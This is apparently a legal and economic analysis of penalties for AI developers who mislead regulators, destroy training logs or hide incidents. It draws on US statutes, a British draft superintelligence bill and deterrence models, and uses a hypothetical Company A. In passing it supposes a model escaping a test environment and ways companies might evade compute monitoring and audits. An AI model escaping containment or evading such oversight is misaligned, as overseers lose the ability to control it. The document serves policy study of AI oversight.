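The draft defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops one, or helps to, commits a crime. Section 17 sets the maximum sentence for an individual at life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction the court must confiscate the relevant weights, data, code and hardware, and normally have them destroyed.

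Prosecutors would not need to show that a superintelligence ever existed. The court would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work materially improved one of several listed capabilities, such as hacking computer systems without human direction. The Model Penal Code similarly presumes danger when someone points a gun at another person.

Section 19 creates the oversight offence. A person commits it by providing false or misleading information under the draft's monitoring rules or its rules on safety precautions, or by destroying, altering or concealing information that those rules require. In either case, the person must intend to conceal information relevant to the government's functions under the law. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. A company that has no such intention but fails to meet a monitoring requirement without a reasonable excuse owes a civil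 penalty instead.

Much of the monitoring falls on suppliers of computing power rather than developers. The government could designate anyone who controls or supplies AI computing capacity in the country. A designated supplier would have to keep a register of who received its compute, how much and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. If Company A rents its chips, the supplier's register could expose the second run even if Company A says nothing. If Company A owns its data centre, the government might designate Company A itself, and a false return meant to hide the run would then fall under section 19.

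Section 25 allows "challenge inspections" of companies with monitoring duties and of anyone the government reasonably suspects of the main offences. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require access to an AI system. They could also test the system without the company watching or recording them, which would make it harder for the company to prepare the model for particular questions. Section 27 lets the government issue a preservation notice, an order to keep specified data or equipment unaltered.

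Section 30 makes it a crime to intentionally obstruct an inspector, or to break an inspection requirement or preservation notice without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is again two years. If Company A had received a notice covering its logs before it wiped them, the prosecutor would not need to prove that it intended to conceal anything. Without a notice, section 19 would apply only if the law already required the company to keep those logs.

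The draft does not impose a general duty on developers to report incidents, so Company A's silence about the escape would not be a crime. But it would require the government to create a self-reporting regime for accidents, open to companies that had taken prescribed precautions. The penalties may still encourage concealment, because a manager who fears life imprisonment for developing the system risks only two more years by destroying the evidence.

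### Fines in force, prison in proposals

The table lists the main provisions. Where it gives no mental state, the authority would not have to prove intention, but might consider it when setting the amount of the penalty.

| Law or bill | Duty | Forbidden conduct | Mental state | Maximum sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report incidents; be truthful about catastrophic risk | Failing to report; materially false statements | None stated; good-faith exception for some statements | $1 million per violation (civil) | In force since January 2026 |
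| New York, RAISE Act | Report incidents | Failing to report | None stated | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (civil) | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Answer the Commission; give access to the model | Refusal; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | Intention or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
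| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Answer national authorities and certifiers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | None stated | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Give auditors access; report incidents | Refusing access; failing to report | None stated | $1 million a day (civil) | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish accurate model reports | False statements or impressions | Knowledge | $1 million a day (civil) | House bill |
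| FRONTIER Act | Obey emergency orders | Violating an order or directing a violation | Wilfulness | 10 years in prison | House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Report incidents | Failing to report | None stated | $2 million a day (civil) | House bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Obey the ban and the pause | Attempting to violate or circumvent them | Intention, as attempts normally require | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Bill in Congress |
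| ControlAI, section 19 | Give true information; keep required records | Deceiving the government; destroying records | Intention to conceal | 2 years in prison | May 2026 draft |
| ControlAI, sections 25, 27 and 30 | Admit inspectors; preserve data | Obstruction; breaking a requirement or notice | Intention for obstruction; otherwise no reasonable excuse | 2 years in prison | May 2026 draft |

None of the enacted provisions in the table carries a prison term. California legislators considered criminal penalties in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one after the industry objected, but the governor still vetoed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the later New York and Illinois legislation before it passed,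 according to a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Industry influence may partly explain the mild sanctions, but legislators may also have doubted that they could define a crime precisely in such a new field.

The United States briefly had something close to an exception. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that was not written for AI but punishes wilful failure to comply with up to a year in prison. Company A's false figure could have fallen under that provision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rule.

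China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require companies to cooperate with inspections and to explain the source and scale of their training data. Violations that amount to crimes lead to prosecution, but other laws define those crimes. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a company that defies a corrective order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The act's prison term, of up to three years, is for people who leak secrets they learn in official work under the act.

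The distinction between civil and criminal sanctions is also less clear in parts of Europe. The AI Act itself does not provide for prison sentences, but it lets member states have courts impose the national fines, and Danish law has traditionally treated regulatory fines as criminal penalties. A company that misled a Danish authority might therefore receive a criminal fine for conduct that would lead to an administrative fine elsewhere.

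Most of the bills contain prison terms, but rarely for defeating oversight. The FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban impose them for defying an order or a prohibition. Under either, a developer that only deceives its auditors faces at most a civil penalty. The Kill Switch Act has no prison terms. Of these texts, only ControlAI's draft includes prison terms for the deception itself.

### What may become law

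Neither House bill is close to passing. The Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee, though Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

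Its prospects may improve after that. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes new Democratic majorities in both houses and many promises to investigate AI companies. The Republican president can still veto bills, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

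Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released the text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

Trahan's revision also bears on whether states could punish obstruction more severely than the federal government. Attempts in Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain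 broadband funds. The Federal Trade Commission has also sought comment on a policy statement favouring preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

None of these measures is a statute, so the California attorney general can still enforce SB 53. But the pressure may lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

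The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state that wanted to imprison managers for hiding incidents could then lose the reporting duty that the crime depends on.

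Her revision would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. A state might argue that a prison term for the same breach makes its law more protective, but nobody has settled who would decide. Even the original bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place, as long as they do not target AI developers. A state prosecutor could therefore charge Company A under ordinary criminal laws against false statements or destroying evidence, if those laws cover what it did.

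## How far does ordinary criminal law reach?

If Company A deceived a US federal agency, filing the false figure and wiping the logs are probably already federal crimes, and wiping the logs carries up to 20 years in prison. Staying silent about the model's escape probably isn't a federal crime. If the authority is a state agency, or the auditor is a private firm, most of the federal offences don't apply. A British prosecutor would have even fewer options.

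None of these general offences mentions AI, but most apply only where someone has a legal power to request information or a duty to provide it. An AI law that creates such powers or duties can therefore expose managers to prison, even if its own penalties for lying are only civil. For example, if the FRONTIER Act passed, a manager who knowingly lied in a registration or an incident report would risk prison under the general criminal law.

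### The false figure

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document they know to be false, or hides a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *False Statements*, the maximum fine is at least $250,000 for an individual and twice that for an organisation.

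A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, whether or not it does. A manager who handed the auditors a false list would therefore commit the full offence even if the electricity supplier had already told them about the second run. The offence also covers unsworn and voluntary statements. A developer that lied to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements, could probably face the same charge.

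Company A's best defence may be that its figure was true, since its first run did use 7 × 10^25 operations. In *Thompson v. United States*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a related statute, on false statements to lenders, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told a company collecting the debt for the federal deposit insurer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether his words were false in context.

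Section 1001 is broader because it also covers fraudulent statements and concealment by a scheme. Even so, the wording of the agency's form could decide the case. Company A's answer is false if the form asks for all the compute used to train the model, but the company can argue that its answer is true if the form asks about "the training run".

If two or more people agreed on the false figure, the prosecutor could add a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The maximum sentence under section 371 is again five years (U.S. Code, *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States*). "Defraud" has an unusually wide meaning here, which the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 923* traces to Supreme Court decisions of 1910 and 1924. In the 1910 decision, the Court read the offence to cover any conspiracy to impair or defeat a lawful function of government.

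The Ninth Circuit's *11.2 Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists what the government must prove. At least two people must have agreed to obstruct a lawful government function by deceitful or dishonest means, and one of them must have done something to carry out the plan. The government need not have lost money, and neither the goal nor the means has to be illegal in itself.

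This charge suits a developer that splits one training effort among three subsidiaries and presents the results as unrelated models. Even if each subsidiary's figure is accurate, the managers have agreed to deceive the agency. Federal prosecutors included the same charge in the Supermicro case of 2026, over AI servers allegedly diverted to China. The Ninth Circuit lets judges tell jurors that someone who misunderstands the law in good faith does not intend to defraud, even if the misunderstanding is irrational. An executive who honestly believed that the second run produced a new model should therefore be acquitted.

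### The wiped logs

The 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company, strongly influenced the federal law on shredding documents. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). As Enron's troubles became public, Andersen told its employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* notes that the firm knew the Securities and Exchange Commission was about to investigate.

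Existing law fitted this conduct badly. The law firm Proskauer explains that courts had tied an older obstruction offence closely to pending court proceedings. Prosecutors instead charged Andersen under a witness-tampering law, arguing that the firm had persuaded other people to shred documents. A jury convicted Andersen, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind. eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the Court's remark that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required".

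Congress had already added two offences to the U.S. Code (2023) in 2002, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Section 1519 punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record, document or tangible object, intending to obstruct or influence an investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. Section 1512(c)(1) punishes anyone who corruptly destroys a record, document or other object to keep it out of an official proceeding, even if the proceeding has not yet begun.

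Section 1519 closely fits what Company A did. The agency had announced an audit, the logs were records, and the company deleted them to keep the auditors from reading them. Company A could argue that it clears old logs every quarter. A jury would then have to be sure that the company meant the deletion to obstruct the audit, and an email telling staff to bring the quarterly clear-out forward by three weeks would be strong evidence. The same section could also cover the false figure because it punishes false entries in records, so a lie in a written report can carry four times the maximum sentence of a spoken lie.

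Destroying hardware raises a different problem, because section 1519 does not cover every physical object. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Yates v. United States* (2015) describes how John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had a crew member throw undersized fish into the Gulf of Mexico to keep them from the authorities. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519, arguing that a fish is a "tangible object", but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. According to the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*, Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information. Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, limited it to things similar to records or documents.

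A hard drive full of training logs meets either test, but a rack of AI chips may not, because its main purpose is to calculate. If Company A scrapped undeclared chips to hide how much compute it owned, the prosecutor might have to rely on section 1512(c)(1), which covers any "object" but requires a link to an official proceeding.

Whether deleting records is a crime may depend more on when they were deleted than on what they were. Carl Marinello, who ran a courier business, paid expenses in cash, kept no tax records and maintained a second set of books, according to Jones Day (2018). Prosecutors charged him with obstructing the administration of the tax code. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marinello v. United States* (2018), seven of the nine justices held that the government must link such conduct to a particular administrative proceeding, such as an investigation or an audit. That proceeding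 must be pending or at least reasonably foreseeable to the accused, and it is not enough that the accused knew the tax authority reviews every return each year.

Company A wiped its logs after the authority announced an audit, so its conduct would meet the *Marinello* test. If it had deleted them two years earlier, when it knew only that the authority checked every developer's annual filing, a prosecution under a statute like the one in *Marinello* would fail. Section 1519 may cover even the earlier deletion, because in *United States v. Gray* (2011) the federal appeals court for New York held that no investigation has to exist or even be likely. *Marinello* interpreted a different statute, but defendants could use its reasoning to argue against such a broad reading.

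### Getting in the auditors' way

Section 1505 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a proceeding pending before a federal agency, punishable by up to five years in prison. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the definition expressly includes withholding or destroying documents. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief under this section for hiding a hack during a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2025. An announced audit would probably count as a pending proceeding if the agency had formal powers to demand evidence. The section would cover the false figure that Company A filed beforehand only if its managers repeated it to the auditors.

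Section 1512(c)(2), which once looked like a stronger alternative, punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding with up to 20 years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) describes how prosecutors used it against Joseph Fischer, who allegedly pushed police during the attack on the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the clause covers only people who impair, or try to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things for use in the proceeding.

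After *Fischer*, the clause still covers a manager who gives investigators invented logs, but not a security guard who blocks the door of the data centre. The Congressional Research Service adds that several courts require an official proceeding to be more formal than a "mere investigation". A routine compliance audit might not qualify, though Company A's deletion could still count as obstruction if the company foresaw a later formal enforcement hearing.

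Section 1516 makes it a crime to obstruct a federal auditor, punishable by up to five years in prison. Federal auditors include contractors who carry out audits or quality inspections for the United States. The accused must intend to deceive or defraud the government. For a frontier developer, the auditor's work must also relate to a person, entity or programme that receives more than $100,000 of federal money in a year through contracts, grants or similar agreements.

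Congress wrote section 1516 to protect public spending, so it fits AI oversight poorly. If Company A sells its model to the Defense Department, deceiving a federal safety auditor might be a crime, since the section does not clearly require that the audit concern the federal money. The section does not cover the same deception if Company A sells only to private customers.

### Silence about the escape

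Federal law has no general offence of failing to tell an agency about a dangerous event. Section 1001 covers hiding a material fact, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it, and the words "trick, scheme, or device" require more than silence. An AI statute could create that duty. Company A would then risk prosecution if its managers had also, for example, disguised the escape as a power failure in the maintenance records. Falsifying those records could also fall under section 1519.

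Misprision, another federal offence, punishes people who know of a felony and actively conceal it. It would apply here only if a person had committed a felony in connection with the escape. An accident in a test environment would not meet that condition, even if the model did things that would be crimes if a human hacker did them.

A conspiracy charge is possible if several managers agreed to mislead the agency about the incident. If they only agreed not to bring it up, the prosecutor would struggle to prove deceit.

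### The British offences

English judges, rather than Parliament, created the offence of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The accused must do something that tends to pervert the course of public justice, and must intend that result; doing nothing is not enough. The course of justice includes court cases and investigations that could lead to them. It can begin before the police arrive if an investigation can already be expected.

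An administrative audit is not clearly part of the course of justice. In *R v Selvage* (1982), the Court of Appeal quashed convictions over a plan to clear penalties from driver licensing records, because no proceedings or relevant investigation were under way or imminent. Company A's deletion would amount to the offence if the company expected the missing run to lead to a prosecution, but the charge would be doubtful if it expected only a civil fine or a warning from the regulator.

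The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly fail to disclose information that one has a legal duty to disclose. The accused must intend to make a gain, or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. The gain or loss must be in money or other property, though keeping what one already has counts as a gain. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

Parliament has not imposed a general duty on frontier developers to report their compute or safety incidents, so a prosecution over Company A's silence would usually fail at the first step. Even with such a duty, the prosecutor would have to prove a financial motive. Hiding the escape to keep a customer's contract might meet that requirement, but a wish to spare the chief executive embarrassment would not.

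The Perjury Act 1911 is more useful against false figures. Section 5 punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a report or return that an Act of Parliament requires or authorises, with up to two years in prison. It would apply to compute reports if Parliament required them. Until then, a developer that misled the government's AI Security Institute during voluntary tests would probably not commit this offence, though misleading the US government in the same way would probably be an offence under section 1001.

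### The offences applied to Company A

The table assumes that a national authority with legal powers received the figure, announced the audit and had a right to know about the escape.

| Offence | Maximum prison term | False figure | Wiped logs | Silence about the escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | 5 years | Yes, if knowingly false | Possibly, as part of a scheme | Only with a trick or scheme |
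| Section 1505 | 5 years | Only if repeated during the audit | Probably | Only if withheld from a pending inquiry |
| Section 1512(c) | 20 years | Unlikely | Yes, if linked to a formal proceeding | No |
| Section 1516 | 5 years | Only if repeated to the auditor | Yes, for recipients of enough federal money | No |
| Section 1519 | 20 years | Yes, in a written report | Yes | Only if records were hidden or falsified |
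| Section 371 | 5 years | Yes, if two or more people agreed | Yes, if two or more people agreed | Only with an agreement to deceive |
| Perverting the course of justice (UK) | Life | Unlikely | Only if a prosecution was in prospect | No |
| Fraud by failing to disclose (UK) | 10 years | Possibly, with a financial motive | No | Only with a duty and a financial motive |
| Perjury Act, section 5 (UK) | 2 years | Yes, if a statute requires the report | No | No |

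### What falls outside the general law

If a company shows a private auditor a doctored log and the auditor unknowingly repeats its contents to a federal agency, prosecutors can treat the company as having caused a false statement. If the auditor spots the forgery, or reports only to the company's board, no false statement reaches the agency. Section 1001, the federal false-statement statute, does not cover attempts, and the United States has no general federal crime of attempt. Securities law forbids misleading the accountants who audit a listed company's finances, but a safety audit is not a financial audit.

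An open refusal is also difficult to punish. A chief executive who turns federal inspectors away has not lied or destroyed anything. Section 1505 might apply if a proceeding is pending and the motive is improper, but the executive may sincerely believe that the inspectors have exceeded their powers. The authority would normally ask a court to order access. An executive who defied that order could be guilty of contempt, which the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice* lists among the six most general obstruction offences.

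A developer that automatically erases its training logs every night, from the first day of training, may never have a particular audit in mind, and one that records nothing has no evidence to destroy. Section 1519 might cover the nightly deletion if prosecutors could prove that its purpose was to frustrate a future regulator, but a company can usually offer a more ordinary reason, such as the cost of storage.

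Finally, the federal offences protect federal functions, so a false report owed only to California or New York is generally not a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Lying in such a report is also not enough for wire fraud, a common federal charge for lies sent electronically, because the Ninth Circuit requires an intent to deprive the victim of money or property.

State laws also apply, but unevenly. In New York, it is a felony to file a written statement with a public office knowing that it is false and intending to defraud the state, with a maximum of four years in prison. That could cover a false incident report once the RAISE Act's duties begin. California makes it a misdemeanour to destroy records that one knows are about to be produced as evidence in a lawful inquiry. The maximum is usually six months in jail, whereas wiping the same logs in a federal investigation could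 carry up to 20 years in prison.

### What a special offence would add

A new crime of filing a false compute figure with a federal agency would largely duplicate sections 1001 and 1519, as would a crime of deleting logs after notice of an audit. Either crime might even carry a lower penalty than existing law. The two-year maximum in ControlAI's British draft is a tenth of the maximum under section 1519.

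A lower maximum penalty has some merit. Justice Kagan thought section 1519 covered Yates's fish, but she called it a bad law, partly because its penalties were too high and gave prosecutors too much leverage. A special offence could distinguish between wiping a training log and falsifying a memo about a minor test. But American prosecutors can usually choose between overlapping statutes, so Congress would also have to restrict the use of section 1519 for the lower maximum to matter.

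A special offence would add more where the general law does not clearly apply. It could criminalise lying to a legally required private auditor, even if the lie never reaches the government, and knowingly withholding a required incident report. It could also make it a crime to refuse entry to an inspector, so that prosecutors need not wait for contempt proceedings. It would also avoid disputes over whether an AI audit counts as an official proceeding.

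Congress already requires accountants who audit listed companies to keep their working papers for five years. Under section 1520, those who knowingly and wilfully fail to do so face up to ten years in prison, even if no investigation was in prospect. A standing duty to keep training logs could follow this model. If the law also required developers to record their runs, the offence could cover those that never create logs.

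New offences don't guarantee prosecutions. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, lists only two convictions for obstructing a federal audit in fiscal year 2026 (*Obstruction of Federal audit*). It lists 12 prosecutions under section 1519 in fiscal year 2025 (*Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*). These counts may cover only part of each year and miss cases in which another offence was the main charge, but they give little reason to expect developers to face trial often.

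Britain would gain more than the United States from a special offence, because it has no equivalent of section 1001 for voluntary statements to government or of section 1519 for records destroyed before a regulatory audit. If a British law required compute reports but created no offences of its own, prosecutors could use the Perjury Act against someone who reported a false figure, but might have no charge to bring against someone who wiped the logs.

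## How heavy must the penalty be to deter concealment?

A penalty deters concealment only if hiding a violation costs a company at least as much, on average, as leaving it in the open. When concealment is hard to prove, the penalty for it may have to be several times the penalty for the violation itself. Few AI laws or bills set penalties this way. Raising the chance of proof usually deters concealment better than raising the penalty.

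### The basic calculation

The modern economics of deterrence starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. A fine deters if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the offence. Suppose Company A expects to earn $50 million from a hidden training run and has a one in four chance of being caught and fined. The fine must then exceed $200 million. If that chance doubles, a fine of just over $100 million is enough.

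In this model, the state can make up for a lower chance of detection with a heavier penalty. Inspectors are expensive, whereas raising the penalty in a statute costs almost nothing. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) attributes to Becker the conclusion that large fines and a small chance of detection are the most efficient way to deter. That conclusion is weaker for frontier developers, because a company may be unable to pay a very large fine and can change its own chance of being caught.

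### When the company cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would remove the danger. The safeguard is well worth buying, because it prevents expected damage of $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million and it doesn't buy the safeguard. Shavell also found that such a company has too little reason to buy insurance and will do too much of the risky activity.

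The same ceiling applies to fines. If the developer could gain $500 million from an offence with a 5% chance of punishment, Becker's formula calls for a fine above $10 billion. The developer can pay only $1 billion, so its expected loss is at most $50 million.

A company with high revenue may still be unable to pay a heavy penalty. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

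Shavell's problem supports regulation before any harm occurs. Suppose the law requires the $200 million safeguard, and an auditor would notice its absence half the time. A fine of a little over $400 million would make installing the safeguard cheaper, on average, than risking the fine. Company A would then face a 50% chance of a fine it can pay, rather than only a 1% chance of a bill it can't. But if it can deceive the auditor, the chance of detection falls towards zero, and the company again has little to fear except the disaster. The economic case for an oversight offence is that it protects the chance of detection on which the fine's deterrent effect depends.

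The risk that a company cannot pay a fine is also an argument for prison, because its managers can still lose years of freedom. Prison is expensive for the state and takes people out of productive work, so economists generally recommend it only for offences that fines cannot deter.

### Adding concealment

In Becker's formula, the state chooses the chance of punishment. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can spend money to reduce that chance, and found that the highest possible fine is then not always best. A heavier fine discourages the violation but also gives offenders more to gain from hiding it. Sanchirico calls this the detection avoidance principle.

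The following model uses five quantities:

- S is the penalty for the underlying violation.
- p is the chance of proving the violation if the company hides nothing.
- C is the penalty for concealment.
- q is the chance of proving concealment.
- k is what concealment costs the company.

Assume that concealment, if the company tries it, makes the violation impossible to prove. A violation left in the open costs the company pS on average, and a hidden one costs qC + k. The company has no reason to hide anything only when

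qC + k ≥ pS.

Suppose S is $100 million, p is 0.6, q is 0.2 and k is $5 million. The open violation costs $60 million on average. Hiding it costs an average of $5 million plus 0.2 × C, so C must be at least $275 million to make hiding as expensive as the open violation. If the legislature sets C equal to S, the prosecutor must be able to prove concealment at least 55% of the time.

With C at $100 million and q at 0.2, a hidden violation costs Company A $25 million, compared with $60 million for an open one. If the violation earns it $40 million, the company will commit it and hide it, whereas the open penalty would have deterred it. Doubling S to $200 million does not help, because the hidden violation still costs $25 million and concealment now saves the company $95 million instead of $35 million. C would have to rise to $575 million to eliminate that saving.

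Raising C also has a limited effect because, as Sanchirico points out, a violator can always hide nothing and face the ordinary penalty. Above $275 million, a higher C adds no deterrence, since the company can violate openly at an expected cost of $60 million. A violation worth $80 million would still be profitable. To deter it, the state has to raise p or S, and then C must rise too.

Nussim and Tabbach (2009) showed in *Deterrence and avoidance* that heavier punishment can even produce more violations. This could happen, for example, if a hypothetical developer had three possible illegal runs, worth $40 million, $5 million and $5 million, and could buy a system for $32 million that would hide all three. If each run carries an expected penalty of $20 million, the developer does best by carrying out only the first run, in the open, and keeping $20 million. If the legislature raises the expected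 penalty to $30 million, the open run leaves $10 million, whereas buying the system and hiding all three leaves $18 million, so the developer commits three violations instead of one.

Assuming that concealment works perfectly overstates Company A's chances of hiding the violation. The company wiped its logs, but the electricity supplier still has the meter readings. If the authority could prove the violation 30% of the time despite the deletion, hiding it would cost the company a further $30 million on average, and C would need to be only $125 million. Records that the company does not control can therefore deter concealment as much as a very large increase in the penalty.

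### Covering up the cover-up

A penalty of $275 million is also enough only if q stays at 0.2 when the penalty rises. A manager who faces a heavier sentence for deleting logs has a stronger reason to delete the record of the deletion. Suppose Company A responds to the higher penalty by spending another $5 million on removing such records, which cuts q to 0.1. With C at $275 million, concealment now costs it $37.5 million on average, again less than the $60 million it would face without concealment.

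Sanchirico argues that this regress has no natural end, because each new penalty gives offenders a reason to hide the conduct it punishes. A single penalty for every layer of concealment does not solve the problem. In his example, a fine rises from $400,000 to $1 million. The offender can spend $1,000 on hiding an earlier cover-up, which lowers the chance of a fine for that cover-up by two percentage points and raises the chance of a fine for the new one by one point. Each percentage point is now worth $6,000 more, so the higher fine adds $12,000 to the expected benefit of hiding and $6,000 to the expected cost. In theory, each layer should carry a heavier penalty than the one before, but in practice a court can rarely tell the layers apart. American sentencing guidelines did the reverse in 2005, recommending about 18 months in prison for a first offender's obstruction and about six more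 for obstructing the obstruction case.

He still sees a case for punishing concealment, because a penalty makes the underlying violation less attractive and people deterred from a first cover-up have no need of a second. But he would focus more on making concealment less effective. For example, investigators can offer employees separate deals, which encourages each to keep private copies of documents the company destroys. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme offers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Either measure raises q without giving the company a new penalty to avoid.

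The penalty needed also depends on the cost of concealment, k. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, stresses that avoiding a legal prohibition is always costly. If Company A keeps no training logs, its engineers will struggle to work out why a run failed. If that raised k to $40 million, a concealment penalty of $100 million would be enough. Regulation can raise k or block concealment in advance, for instance by requiring developers to lodge copies of their logs with an outside body as they train. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare such advance regulation with later punishment and find that advance regulation reduces the incentive to hide where it is feasible.

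Developers can also choose how to hide. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when several forms of tax evasion carry the same penalty, taxpayers pick the one that is hardest to find. If the law punished every form of concealment alike, Company A would choose the one with the lowest q. On the figures above, a method that prosecutors could prove 40% of the time needs a penalty of $137.5 million, and one they could prove 10% of the time needs $550 million. A statute that punishes deleting logs more severely than never creating them may lead developers to stop creating logs.

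### The model applied to AI laws

The table applies the model to existing penalties. It keeps p at 0.6, leaves out k, and shows how often prosecutors would have to prove concealment to deter it. A figure above 1 means that even certain proof would not be enough. For the British draft, the table counts a life sentence as 20 years in custody.

| Law or bill | Penalty for the violation | Penalty for concealment | Chance of proof needed |
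|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover | 3% of turnover | 0.6 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 3% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 1.8 |
| FRONTIER Act, verification duties | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | 0.6 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | 10 years in prison | 20 years under section 1519 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligence ban | 20 years in prison | 20 years under section 1519 | 0.6 |
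| ControlAI's draft, individuals | Life imprisonment | 2 years in prison | 6.0 |

The best ratio in the table comes from the American law on destroying records, not from an AI bill. But the table's figures are maximums, and a manager cares about the sentence a court is likely to impose. Sanchirico calculated 18 months for a first offender, far below the 20-year maximum.

ControlAI's British draft has the largest gap between the penalties for the main offence and for concealment. The life sentence would apply both to developing a superintelligence and to intentionally working towards AI systems that largely automate AI research, which a frontier developer is more likely to do. If a life sentence is counted as 20 years, an executive with a 60% chance of conviction faces an average of 12 years in prison. Destroying the evidence risks at most two years, even if conviction for that is certain.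 On these assumptions, hiding the evidence reduces the expected sentence whenever the chance of conviction for the main offence is above 10%. If prosecutors could prove concealment only 20% of the time, that threshold would fall to 2%.

Raising the maximum sentence for concealment to life imprisonment would not fully solve this, because prosecutors would still have to prove concealment as often as the main offence. The offence of perverting the course of justice closes part of the gap once a prosecution is in prospect, so the two-year maximum matters most for someone who misleads the monitors long before any investigation.

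For companies, by contrast, the draft caps the main fine for development at 10% of worldwide turnover, plus a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the offence continues, but it sets no cap on the fine for concealment. A court could therefore impose a larger fine for concealment than for development. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the fine would have to be about 30% of turnover to deter concealment.

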